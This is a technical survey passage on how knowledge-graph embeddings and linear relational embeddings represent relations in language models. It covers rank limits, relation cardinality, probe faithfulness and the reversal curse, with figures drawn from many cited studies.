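DistMult gives a fact and its reverse the same score, but this may not matter if nobody asks the reversed question. On the Freebase sample, its MRR of 0.80 matched RotatE's. Sun and colleagues explain that most Freebase relations have different kinds of subjects and objects. DistMult gives "the USA has the nationality Obama" the same score as the true fact, but a country is never a plausible subject for that relation. In WordNet, nearly every entity is a word, so either order is plausible, and DistMult's MRR was 0.80 compared with RotatE's 0.95.

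The collapse of one-to-many relations only partly explains why they are hard to predict. When predicting objects in the Freebase sample, RotatE reached an MRR of 0.91 on many-to-one relations and 0.61 on one-to-many relations. ComplEx doesn't force objects to coincide, but its MRR also fell, from 0.87 to 0.66. Other correct answers didn't lower these scores, because the test removed them from each ranking. One-to-many facts may also be harder to guess from the rest of the graph.

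### How many dimensions a bilinear model needs

With long enough vectors, RESCAL can represent any set of triples. Wang and colleagues prove this by giving each of the N entities its own coordinate, which is 1 for that entity and 0 for all others. The score sᵀMo, where M is the relation's matrix, then equals a single entry of M, so M can store the right answer for every pair of entities. They prove the same for ComplEx, using vectors whose length is N times the number of relations. DistMult cannot represent some sets of triples at any vector length, because swapping the subject and object never changes its score.

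A lookup table of this kind stores facts but doesn't help predict new ones, and it needs very long vectors. Wang and colleagues also show that for some sets of facts, every bilinear model needs vectors of length at least about N/32, which is more than 31,000 for a million entities.

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2025) extends such limits to every model that scores objects by taking the dot product of a query vector and an object vector as its last step, even if a large neural network computes the query vector. If the vectors have length d, the table of all scores has rank at most d, which can rule out some rankings. With d = 1, for example, the objects lie on a line, and a query can only rank them from left to right or from right to left. Three objects have six possible orders, so four of them are impossible. Producing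 every order of N objects requires vectors of length at least N − 1.

But a particular relation may need far fewer dimensions, especially if each subject has only one object. Number the 287 chief executives in Hernandez and colleagues' data from 1 to 287, and give number t the vector (t, t²). For a company run by number a, let the query vector be (2a, −1). The score is then

2at − t² = a² − (t − a)²

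which is highest at t = a. For a company run by number 5, executives 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. Two dimensions are thus enough to rank the right executive first for every company.

Badreddine and colleagues use a more general version of this idea, which goes back to work from 1985. If no query has more than c correct answers, 2c + 1 dimensions are enough to score every correct object above zero and every incorrect one below. They caution that training may struggle to find such solutions. The example shows why, since the right executive for the company run by number 287 scores 82,369 and the runner-up scores 82,368, so a tiny error in the query changes the answer.

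Queries with many correct answers can need more dimensions. One query in a version of the Freebase sample has 4,364 correct objects, for which the formula gives 8,729 dimensions. Badreddine and colleagues reduced this to 1,185 by placing objects that often occur together next to each other. Matching exact scores also takes more dimensions than ranking the correct answers first. For a one-to-one relation with N objects, it takes at least N − 1 dimensions.

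Badreddine and colleagues tested whether rank limits matter in practice by replacing the final dot product with a non-linear output layer. On a biomedical graph with 93,773 entities, this raised DistMult's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) from 0.80 to 0.84 with vectors of length 1,000. On the Freebase graph, which has 14,541 entities, it lowered MRR from 0.33 to 0.31. Rank seems to constrain performance on large, dense graphs but not on smaller ones.

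### Predicting performance from the type of relation

These proofs show what a model can represent, but not how well it will predict facts it hasn't seen. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), in *On Understanding Knowledge Graph Representation*, tried to predict that from the meaning of a relation. They started from a theory of word vectors, in which words have similar vectors if they appear near the same other words, and sorted relations into three types:

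- Highly related: the subject and object share part of their meaning, as "clean" and "tidy" do. A model can detect this by multiplying, which picks out the coordinates that should match.
- Specialisation: one of the two also has some extra meaning. Leipzig is an urban centre, but it has associations that urban centres in general lack. Representing the difference takes an added vector as well.
- Context shift: the subject and object each have some meaning of their own, as an aircraft and its cabin do. This also takes both operations.

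They predicted that highly related pairs would be easiest for every model, and that a model that both multiplies and adds would do best overall. MuRE is such a model, since it weights the subject's coordinates and then adds a vector. The scores below are the share of WordNet queries with the correct answer in the top ten.

| Relation | Type | TransE | DistMult | MuRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivationally related form | Highly related | 93% | 96% | 97% |
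| See also | Highly related | 59% | 67% | 73% |
| Is an instance of | Specialisation | 22% | 47% | 54% |
| Has part | Context shift | 4% | 28% | 35% |
| Is a kind of | Specialisation | 2% | 19% | 28% |

The results broadly fit the predictions. The main exception is "is a kind of", which did worst although it made up 40% of the data. Allen and colleagues suggest that its long hierarchical chains may be the reason.

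Relation type is hard to separate from symmetry here, because "see also" and the other highly related relations mostly hold in both directions. In TuckER, another model that Allen and colleagues tested, the relation matrices scored 0.50 to 0.54 for symmetry on these relations and at most 0.13 on the rest, where 1 means perfectly symmetric. A symmetric relation can also be easier to predict simply because the reverse of a test fact may be in the training data. The researchers dropped the relation "similar to" partly for this reason, but the same overlap may have made other relations easier to predict.

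For "is a kind of", DistMult and MuRE both classified all of the training facts as true, but DistMult did so for only 2% of the test facts and MuRE for 22%. The models had enough capacity to store this relation but lacked a way to infer new cases of it.

### An LRE as a bilinear scorer

An LRE turns a subject's hidden state s into Ws + b, with the scaling factor β folded into W. The language model's output map then takes the dot product of the result with an output vector u_o for each word o. The word's score is

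u_o · (Ws + b) = u_oᵀWs + u_o · b

This ignores a step in which the model rescales the state before its output map. The first term is a RESCAL score. The second depends on the object but not on the subject. *STaR* has a term of the same kind and explains that, for "is located in", it can lower the scores of answers such as "Bill" or "Mary" whatever the subject is.

An LRE differs from RESCAL mainly in using separate vectors for subjects and objects. It represents Ann with a hidden state from a middle layer when she is the subject and with an output vector when she is the object. This removes every limit that comes from giving an entity one vector for both roles. The TransE argument about marriage depends on Ann having the same vector in both equations. In an LRE, one equation takes Ann's hidden state to Bob's output vector and the other takes Bob's hidden state to Ann's output vector, so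 they don't conflict. DistMult's problem with direction also disappears, because swapping the two people brings in different vectors.

Rastogi and Van Durme tested how much separate vectors help with relations that are one-way but form chains, such as "is a kind of". For example, a dog is a kind of animal and an animal is a kind of organism, so a dog is a kind of organism. They proved that if RESCAL's matrix guarantees this inference for all possible vectors, the matrix must be symmetric, so the model will also accept the reversed facts. A real graph has only finitely many entities, but they expected the problem to grow with the number of entities.

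RESCAL was trained on 16,255 kinds of living thing from WordNet, using all the true facts and an equal number of false ones. With vectors of length 50, it accepted every true fact and rejected 93% of the false ones, but it rejected only 58% of reversed facts, in which the subject and object are swapped. At length 400, it rejected 69% of reversed facts, and its mistakes included "a fruit tree is a kind of mango". Using separate subject and object vectors makes a good solution possible, but training doesn't always find it. Separate vectors raised the share of reversed facts rejected to 91% at length 400, but only to 65% at length 50, where the share of all false facts rejected fell from 93% to 55%.

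LREs also lack some useful guarantees that RotatE provides. In RotatE, learning "parent of" determines "child of", because one is the inverse rotation of the other. An LRE for "parent of" doesn't determine one for "child of", because reading "child of" starts from a different set of hidden states. An LRE takes a middle-layer state as input and outputs a last-layer state, so the output of "father" can't be fed directly into "mother". LREs therefore avoid RotatE's problem with the order of composition, but they don't compose automatically.

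A matrix W can also represent many-to-one relations, because it can map some directions to zero. For example, it can map the different hidden states of 200 people born in France to the same answer. TransE and RotatE cannot do this, because adding a vector or rotating never maps two different points to the same point.

Two limits carry over to LREs. An LRE ends in a dot product, so the rank limits that Badreddine and colleagues prove apply to it. It also uses one fixed map, given by W and b, for each relation. If a language model encoded the chief executives of banks differently from those of airlines, the same W and b would have to work for both groups, and might not work for either.

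Rank is unlikely to be the reason an LRE fails to name chief executives, since two dimensions are enough to put one right answer first and GPT-J's states have thousands. But the two-dimensional solution worked only because the entity vectors could be trained until the relation fit, whereas a monitor has to use a language model's hidden states as they are. For the LRE to work, the company's state has to encode the executive in a form that one linear map can extract, and no theorem about embeddings guarantees that.

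## Cardinality: how many answers a relation has

LREs reproduce most countries' capitals but very few people's fathers, although both relations count as one-to-one. A country has one capital, and two countries almost never share one. A person has one father, and few people in a typical dataset share a father. Part of the difference between the relations is easy to miss because "cardinality" covers three quantities: objects per subject, subjects per object (k) and the size of the answer set. The two relations match on the first two but differ on the third, since the data contain 24 capitals and 968 fathers.

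### A linear equation for pairs of words

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that one-to-one relations are easier to represent linearly. They call a relation linear if there are two matrices, L and R, such that

La + Rb = 0

holds when the words with vectors a and b are related, and fails when they are not. Real data rarely fit perfectly, so the researchers look for matrices that make La + Rb as short as possible for related pairs while keeping its squared length at 1 or more for every unrelated pair. The error is the average squared length for related pairs, so 0 is a perfect fit.

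They tested 40 relations between words, ten of each kind, with vectors from three models. GloVe is a 2014 method that gives each word one fixed vector, while RoBERTa (2019) and ModernBERT (2025) are neural language models.

| Kind of relation | Example | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | singular to plural | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivational | adjective to adverb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
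| Encyclopedic | country to language | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lexicographic | part to whole | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The part–whole relation, where most words have several partners, had an error above 1 in all three models, meaning that related pairs were on average further from zero than the minimum for unrelated pairs. Antonyms with few extra partners had an error of about 0.33. The paper concludes that one-to-one relations are more likely to be linear in these models.

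Much of this pattern, however, would appear in any model. Take three facts about official languages: India has Hindi and English, and Jamaica has English. If the equation holds for all three, then

L·India + R·Hindi = 0
L·India + R·English = 0
L·Jamaica + R·English = 0

Adding the first and third lines and subtracting the second gives

L·Jamaica + R·Hindi = 0

so the equation also makes Hindi a language of Jamaica. The paper does not draw this consequence, but it follows from the definition whatever the vectors are. It also sets a minimum error. If the fit keeps Jamaica–Hindi at length 1 or more, the lengths for the three true pairs must add up to at least 1, and their average squared length is then at least 1/9, or about 0.11.

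Nedumpozhimana and colleagues noticed that India fits better with Hindi and Malayalam than with English, and suggest that English has a looser association with India. A simpler algebraic explanation is that English connects India to many other countries, and each connection creates false pairs that the fit has to separate from the true ones.

Having several objects causes trouble only when there is overlap. A mother can have three children without creating a false pair, because no child has a second mother. Many-to-one relations are safe for the same reason. The paper's counts support this. It describes the derivational relations as one-to-one, but the largest counts among them are 202 related and 20,200 unrelated pairs. Those counts fit a relation with 101 words on one side and 202 on the other, which would give each of the 101 words two partners, yet the error was still 0.

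A zero error is also weak evidence that a model encodes a relation linearly, because having more dimensions than related pairs can be enough to produce it. Joining two GloVe vectors of 300 numbers gives 600 numbers for each pair. If a relation has 200 related pairs, their joined vectors span at most 200 dimensions, so at least 400 directions are perpendicular to all of them. A matrix that acts only on those directions maps every related pair to exactly 0. Nearly any other pair has some component in those directions, so scaling up the matrix pushes the squared length of that pair's output above 1. For a one-to-one relation, this method would give zero error even if every word had a random vector.

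The method in the paper's appendix uses only 300 of the 600 directions, but the argument still holds. No derivational relation has more than 202 pairs, which leaves at least 98 directions free. RoBERTa and ModernBERT have longer vectors, so they leave more directions free.

The encyclopedic relations have at most 284 pairs, few enough that their GloVe error would also be 0 if no pairs overlapped. Their errors therefore seem to mostly measure how much the lists of pairs overlap, which would explain why three such different models have nearly the same error on them.

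Xia and Kalita provide better evidence that word forms are linear. Their LREs gave the same answer as GPT-J for 95% of word forms. They built each LRE from eight pairs and tested it on other words, so memorising those pairs could not explain the result.

LREs don't have the overlap problem. Like the limits of TransE under exact fit, that problem comes from requiring related items to map to the same point. An LRE ends in a dot product, which can handle the language example in two dimensions. Suppose the vector for Hindi is (1, 0), the vector for English is (0, 1), and the map sends India to (1, 1) and Jamaica to (0, 1). The three true pairs then score 1 and Jamaica–Hindi scores 0.

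### Subjects per object

If many subjects share each answer, a monitor has fewer answers to tell apart and more examples of each. Rohweder and colleagues tested whether this makes relations easier to read, using 28 relations whose subjects are named things such as people, countries and companies. Across these relations, k ranges from 1 to 189, and its rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.355 (1 would mean that both rank the relations in the same order). With so few relations, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.064).

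The table shows some of the relations, with the answer counts from Hernandez and colleagues, who compiled the data.

| Relation | Distinct answers in the data | k | Faithfulness on OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to its capital | 24 | 1.0 | 88% |
| Lead singer to their band | 21 | 1.0 | 86% |
| Person to their father | 968 | 1.0 | 7% |
| Company to its chief executive | 287 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Person to their university | 69 | 1.3 | 59% |
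| Landmark to its country | 91 | 9.2 | 80% |
| First name to gender | 2 | 9.5 | 53% |
| Athlete to their sport | 5 | 63.6 | 95% |
| Athlete to their position | 14 | 68.0 | 61% |
| Landmark to its continent | 5 | 189.4 | 92% |

Relations with k = 1 cover almost the whole range of scores, so a low k alone is a weak predictor of whether an LRE will work.

Rohweder and colleagues found a clearer effect of k after controlling for salience, meaning how readily the model brings up the answer before anyone asks for it. They predicted each relation's faithfulness from salience and compared the prediction with the actual value. Faithfulness was much higher than predicted for gender (by 29 percentage points), university (26) and continent (24), and much lower for father (38), mother (30) and chief executive (26). Across relations, the difference between actual and predicted faithfulness had a rank correlation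 of 0.60 with k (p = 0.001).

They explain the good results by elimination, since an LRE with only a handful of possible answers can succeed even if the subject's state doesn't identify the right one. For two of the three relations, though, the LRE may hardly use information about the subject. OLMo answers "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university data, or 59%, because so many university names begin with that word. The LRE's faithfulness is also 59%, the same score a map would get by always returning "University". For gender, always returning the same answer would match the model about half the time, and the LRE matched it 53% of the time.

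In another experiment, they removed the part of the LRE that depends on the subject, so the output was nearly the same for every subject. The remaining part still gave the right sport for 6 of 24 athletes and the right position for 7 of 24, but it gave the right capital for none of 22 countries. A high score on a relation with few answers should therefore be compared with the score from always giving the most common answer.

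Scoring only the first token can also change a relation's cardinality. Two relations map US presidents to their birth and election years, and both initially had a faithfulness of 100%. OLMo's tokenizer treats the space before a number as a separate token, so the scored answer for every president was the same space. When the researchers moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 74% for birth years and 79% for election years. Even these scores don't measure whether the full year is right, because the tokenizer splits 1743 into "174" and "3".

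Finally, k depends on how much data the researchers collected. The gender data have 19 names and two answers, so k is 9.5. The occupation data have 821 people and 31 answers, so k is 26.5. By this measure, gender answers are less widely shared than occupation answers, but only because the list of names is short. With 1,900 names, k would be 950, but the gender of any one name would be no easier to read.

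### The size of the answer set

The number of distinct answers a relation has predicts faithfulness much better. Neither paper reports this correlation, but combining their tables gives it. Across the same 28 relations, the rank correlation between the number of answers and OLMo's faithfulness is about −0.70, so relations with more answers tend to score lower. Without the relations for fathers, mothers and chief executives, the correlation is still about −0.58. With GPT-J's faithfulness instead of OLMo's, the correlation across all 28 relations is about −0.71.

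The pattern also holds when k stays the same. Eight of the relations have a k of 1.0:

- The three with 21 to 24 answers score between 86% and 92%.
- Pokémon evolutions, with 44 answers, score 32%, and superheroes' real identities, with 100, score 50%.
- The three with 287 or more answers score between 5% and 7%.

But when k is 1, each new answer brings a new subject, so relations with more answers also have more subjects. A list of 24 countries can include only famous ones, but a list of nearly a thousand people will include some about whom the model has learned little. Obscure subjects may therefore explain part of the correlation.

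An experiment by Rohweder and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tested the LRE on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, nine from the original data and 13 that they added. OLMo gave all 22 capitals correctly. The LRE recovered seven of the original nine but only five of the 13 new ones, which appear less often in text. Every country in this test has a different capital, so k cannot explain the difference.

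For one-to-one relations, the size of the answer set also depends on the sample. A dataset of 24 people would have about 24 fathers, roughly the same number as the capitals, but there is no reason to expect the LRE to start predicting them correctly. Its predictions come from the model's whole vocabulary, which is the same for every relation, rather than from the dataset's list of answers.

Comparatives and past tenses don't fit the pattern either, because LREs read them well even though they have many answers. Having many answers makes a relation harder to read only if the map can't compute a new answer from the subject. The past tense of a regular verb can be derived from the verb, but other facts about a child rarely determine the father's first name.

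### Capacity and generalisation

Two dimensions are enough in principle to rank one right answer first, as the example with numbered chief executives showed. So the number of possible fathers doesn't explain why linear maps fail on the father relation.

That example works because its vectors lie on a curve, with none inside the shape formed by the others. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) explain that a word whose output vector lies inside that shape cannot get the top score for any hidden state. They searched seven language models and 143 translation models for such words and found them in only 13 of the translation models. The affected words were mostly rare or garbled.

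In two dimensions the right answer wins by only a tiny margin, but longer vectors allow a much larger one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that one can choose 1,024 vectors of 60 numbers, each number +1 or −1, so that every vector has a dot product of 60 with itself and at most 45 with any other. That is enough vectors for all 968 fathers, with a margin of at least 15, and GPT-J's hidden states are longer still, at 4,096 numbers. More simply, the output map cannot lack capacity, because the model has just produced the LRE's target name through that same map, so a state that leads to that name must exist.

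The hard part is finding one linear map that works for people outside the examples. If the hidden state at each person's name contains a block of numbers that encodes the father's name, using the same code for everyone, a map that copies this block will work for new people. But if the state contains only a label for the person, which later layers use to look up the father, a linear map fitted to 100 people can't be used to predict the father of anyone else.

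Ravfogel and colleagues produced both cases in a small one-layer transformer. They trained it on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, each pairing every subject with a different random answer, so every relation had a k of 1 and 4,096 possible answers. In one version, training could change the subjects' vectors. In the other, the vectors stayed at their random starting values, so the model had to store the facts in its later weights. With vectors of 512 numbers, both versions memorised all 16 relations perfectly.

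The researchers then fitted a linear map from subject vectors to answers for each relation and tested it on other subjects. No two subjects shared an answer, so every correct answer in the test was new to the map. The maps were almost always right with trained vectors but did no better than chance with fixed vectors. Both versions of the model learned the same kind of facts with the same cardinality and accuracy but stored them in different places, so cardinality cannot explain the difference in the maps' performance.

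*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between capacity and generalisation in text search. Its models represent questions such as "Who likes apples?" and short descriptions of people as vectors, and use dot products to find the two people who match each question. One model's top ten results included only 2.8% of the correct people after fine-tuning on a separate training set, but 99.8% after fine-tuning on the test questions themselves. Even with vectors of 32 numbers, fine-tuning on the test questions gave 98.4%. The vectors were therefore large enough to encode the correct matches, but training on other questions didn't teach the model to encode them.

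A map can sometimes generalise to new answers from very few examples. The LREs that predicted capitals so well in GPT-J were each built from eight countries and tested only on capitals that were not among those examples. GPT-J therefore seems to encode capitals in much the same way across countries.

More training examples may also help. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five pretrained language models, using 80% of the subjects for each relation and testing on the rest. They trained the probes to predict the output vector of the correct answer's first token directly. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank averaged 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. The tests on people covered relations such as birthplace, occupation and religion but not parents, so they don't show whether a probe trained on hundreds of examples could read fathers' names.

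Probe accuracy also depends on how the tokenizer splits names. Ravfogel and colleagues trained another one-layer transformer on 42 real relations, including films' directors and companies' founders, and it memorised 99.4% of the facts. Linear probes on the initial vectors got 71% of answers right for new subjects when each word was a separate token, and more than 97% when each name was a single token. Large language models usually split names into several tokens, which may be another reason their facts about people are hard to read.

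### Relations with several objects

Existing LRE scores barely measure how well an LRE captures one-to-many relations. Hernandez and colleagues list one object for each subject, even where several are correct, and their faithfulness metric compares only the LRE's top answer with the model's. If GPT-J's top answer for the colour of apples is "red", an LRE that also returns "red" counts as faithful, wherever it ranks "green". Their 78% score for the outside colour of fruit therefore covers only one colour per fruit. For future work, they suggest comparing the full range of the model's answers.

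Tests of knowledge-graph embeddings do include relations with several correct objects. Biswas, Dimitrov and Dietze, in *Evaluating KG Embeddings for Link Prediction*, found that embedding models do best on one-to-one relations and worst on many-to-many ones.

A fuller test of an LRE would check whether all of a subject's correct objects rank above all the wrong ones. The formula that Badreddine and colleagues use shows that a few dimensions are enough in theory, but Weller and colleagues note that such solutions generally need unlimited precision.

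Requiring a clear margin raises the number. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that every possible set of c objects must be the correct answer to some question. If correct objects must outscore wrong ones by at least 2γ, Weller and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions d must satisfy

d ≥ log(number of possible sets) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With a million objects and a margin of 0.2, this gives at least 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

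These are minimum values, and training needs more. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, to fit every possible pair of objects. Vectors of 4 numbers could handle 10 objects, 20 numbers 120 objects, and 40 numbers 460 objects. Extending the curve to 4,096 numbers gives about 250 million objects. Real relations also use only a small fraction of the possible sets, so a language model's hidden states should have enough room for subjects with a few objects each. They could run out of room for subjects with hundreds of objects, such as a country and all its landmarks.

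## Symmetric and inverse relations

Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, so Tom Cruise is her son. A knowledge-graph embedding such as RotatE infers the second fact from the first because it represents inverse relations as opposite rotations. However, *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B.

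"The Reversal Curse" (Berglund et al., 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", using 30 facts in each order and 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the description first, the largest model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it never could, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Models easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the problem lies in recall.

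Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities and their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. This comparison is less controlled, because GPT-4's training data are secret and the parents are mostly less famous than their children.

Newer models show a smaller gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Its direct questions ask for the entity that comes second in the source text, and its reverse questions ask for the one that comes first. Of the facts GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% in the direct order and 74% in reverse. All but one model did worse in reverse. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its gap shrank from 9 points to 2.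 In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any model, so the models can often recognise a reversed fact they fail to recall.

### Why recall depends on direction

Left-to-right training explains much of the reversal curse. Given the sentence "Ann is the mother of Carl", a model is trained to predict "Carl" from "Ann" but not "Ann" from "Carl", as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out.

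In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this explanation with two training methods that hide words and make the model restore them. Both methods taught models to reverse facts from "A is B" to "B is A". On facts about invented celebrities, reversal accuracy was 86.4% for BERT-Large and 45.0% for Gemma-3 4B. It fell to 0% when the researchers never hid A, so that the model never had to predict it.

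Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested the effect of word order separately from that of the relation's meaning. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented people. After training on "A is the father of B", a model could often answer "Who is the son of A?", which uses the inverse relation but keeps A before B. It did much worse on "Who is the father of B?", which uses the original relation but starts from B. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders.

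Order is only one cause of the reversal curse. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, and the one that Zhu and colleagues trained had almost no gap between the two directions. But *DiffER* (2026) reports that such models can still show the curse, and attributes this to names that the model processes in fragments, training data that favour one direction, and missing statements of the inverse relation.

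In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) found that ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts when each entity was a single trainable vector instead of a name, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. The models failed when entities had names made of several tokens. Wang and Sun suspect that a transformer builds one representation of a person in its lower layers when it reads the name and another in its upper layers when it is about to produce the name, but doesn't learn that both represent the same person. This matters for linear monitors because LREs have the same split between subject and object vectors, so nothing connects the two directions of a fact.

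The failure isn't inherent to left-to-right models. Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a one-billion-parameter model's reversal accuracy from near zero to 50% by changing only the fine-tuning data (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, 2026).

### Models that learned to reverse facts

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, studied what changes inside a model that can reverse facts. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, with eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. Each fact was written as a bare sentence such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall", meaning that Emily's husband is Curtis. The training text contained all 36 facts about each family for half of the families, but left out the 12 father and mother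 facts for the rest, which the model had to infer. For example, it could work out that Jacob's father is Curtis from the facts that Curtis's son is Jacob and Emily's husband is Curtis.

The researchers trained 27 transformers from scratch, each with 206 million parameters and 12 layers. The runs differed in their random seed and in weight decay, a training setting that discourages memorisation by pulling a model's weights towards zero. Every model learned its training facts perfectly, but all those with weight decay below 1.0 failed to infer the missing parents. With stronger weight decay, some models inferred nearly all of them and others still failed.

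Kim and colleagues then compared models that inferred over 98% of the missing facts with models that inferred under 40%. They took the hidden state at the end of each person's name and tried three probes:

- The linear probe was an LRE, built from the average Jacobian of ten examples.
- The translational probe added a fixed vector to the subject's state, as TransE does, and compared the result with the object's state.
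- The bilinear probe gave each pair of people the score sᵀMo, as RESCAL does. The researchers fitted a matrix M for each relation using 1,250 people from 125 families.

The probes were tested on 125 other families. Each family has only three possible answers for any relation (three husbands, for instance), so a probe that identifies the right family but not the subject is right one time in three.

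In the models that could infer the missing facts, the bilinear probe peaked above 95% in layers 6 to 9, while the other two probes stayed near or below 33% on average. All three probes did badly in the models that couldn't infer those facts.

The test families all came from the half with complete facts, so every model had learned every fact that the probes tested for. The linear probe therefore missed facts that the models knew, and the bilinear probe did too in the models that couldn't reverse relations. The bilinear probe's accuracy is better evidence of how a model stores a fact than of whether the model knows it.

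### Inverting, composing and editing

Kim and colleagues next asked whether the fitted matrices behave like the relations themselves. They transposed the husband matrix, swapping its rows and columns, and found that it worked as a probe for wives. Brother and sister matrices gave the same result. But this follows from the way they fitted the probe. For any matrix,

sᵀMᵀo = oᵀMs

so the transposed husband matrix gives (Curtis, Emily) exactly the score that the original gives (Emily, Curtis). In these families, the list of true wife pairs is also the list of true husband pairs with each pair swapped. With the same regularisation setting, the regression must therefore produce a wife matrix that is the transpose of the husband matrix, whatever the model's hidden states look like. The inversion test adds almost nothing to the evidence from the bilinear probe.

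The composition test is more informative. Kim and colleagues multiplied the matrices for "mother" and "husband" and used the product to find fathers, and did the same for three other pairs of relations. Multiplying a child's state by the mother matrix gives a vector. The mother probe works as long as this vector has a higher dot product with the mother's state than with anyone else's. Composition also requires the vector to work in place of the mother's state as input to the husband matrix, which the regression doesn't guarantee. Composition was accurate in the models that could reverse facts, in the same middle layers where the bilinear probe worked, and failed in the other models.

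In the last experiment, for each of 50 women in the training data, they taught each model that she had a different husband by retraining part of a single layer on one sentence stating the new marriage. They then checked whether the model also treated her as the new husband's wife, and him and her children as father and children. Nearly every edit changed the target fact. In models that could reverse facts, the related facts usually changed too, but in the others they almost never did. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that existing editing methods for language models may also change a fact in one direction and leave the reverse unchanged.

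Across models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy predicted how well edits spread, with an R² of 0.939. This is less impressive than it sounds because the successful runs inferred missing facts almost perfectly and the others did badly. Two groups that far apart produce a high R² even if probe accuracy doesn't predict the spread of edits within either group. A simple test of whether the model can answer reversed questions might predict the spread just as well.

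### Was the linear probe at a disadvantage?

Like an LRE, the bilinear probe multiplies the subject's state by a fixed matrix and then takes dot products, but with the candidates' hidden states instead of the model's output vectors. An auditor with a list of candidates could run each name through the model and use the probe as a linear monitor. The result from Kim and colleagues therefore doesn't show that the models store family facts in a form that linear maps can't read.

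The two probes also had different tasks. The bilinear probe is given every candidate's state, which can encode the surname because the surname is part of the text. It can find the right family by matching surnames, even if the model has learned nothing about that family. The LRE has to produce a first name, such as "Curtis", from Emily's state alone, so reaching one in three is harder for it.

Kim and colleagues fitted the bilinear matrices to the correct answers for 1,250 people, but they computed the LRE from the model without fitting it to any answers. Using 500 examples instead of ten didn't help the LRE, so the problem wasn't simply a shortage of examples, but a trained linear map might still have worked. On real language models, Ravfogel and colleagues found that linear maps trained on many subjects could predict the output vectors of correct answers, which earlier work with Jacobians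 had failed to do.

But training may not close the gap. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained compressed linear maps for many relations at once. On the 47 relations from Hernandez and colleagues, these maps beat Jacobian LREs, which averaged 41%. But on new subjects from a larger set of 79 relations, the trained maps averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer.

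The missing control is a linear map trained on the same 1,250 people to predict either the object's state or the first token of the object's name. The composition result suggests that predicting the state would work. It is unclear whether the name could also be read, and that question matters more to an auditor who has no list of candidates. Kim and colleagues also caution that they don't know whether large pretrained models, which are trained on messier text, form bilinear structure.

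### Evidence on symmetry itself

Kim and colleagues call husband and wife symmetric, but none of their eight relations is strictly symmetric. Curtis is Emily's husband, for example, but she is his wife. In the models that could reverse facts, the translational probe read husbands and wives well but scored near zero on brothers and sisters. Neither cardinality nor inversion can explain this difference, because in this data each person has at most one spouse and at most one sibling, and both pairs of relations are inverses. Spouses share children in these families and siblings don't, which may make the arrangement of spouses' states more regular.

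The study by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test of symmetry. Their models learned symmetric relations, such as "friend", and inverse pairs, such as "father" and "son", from the same kind of text. When the question order was the same, accuracy was similar for both. Symmetric relations had an advantage when the training text was less varied. In one test, models were given a new fact in the prompt and had to complete its counterpart. Models trained on five differently worded paragraphs about each group of people succeeded 89.6% of the time for symmetric relations and 66.6% for inverse pairs. With ten paragraphs, the figures were 97% and 95%. One likely reason is that a symmetric relation uses the same word in both directions, whereas an inverse pair also requires learning which two words go together. These tests measured the models' answers and didn't use linear probes.

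Large pretrained models can answer a question about a symmetric relation differently when the names are swapped. He, He and colleagues (2025, *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*) asked OLMo2-32B questions such as "Is X married to Y?" and then swapped the names. OLMo's training text is public, so they could count how often each name appears in it. In the first two columns below, one name appears at least 100,000 times and the other at most 1,000 times. The figures are the share of true facts for which the model answered yes.

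| Relation | Common name first | Rare name first | Both names common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married to | 71% | 45% | 67% |
| Has a sibling | 79% | 68% | 78% |
| Twinned with | 18% | 11% | 23% |
| Shares a border with | 15% | 14% | 67–68% |

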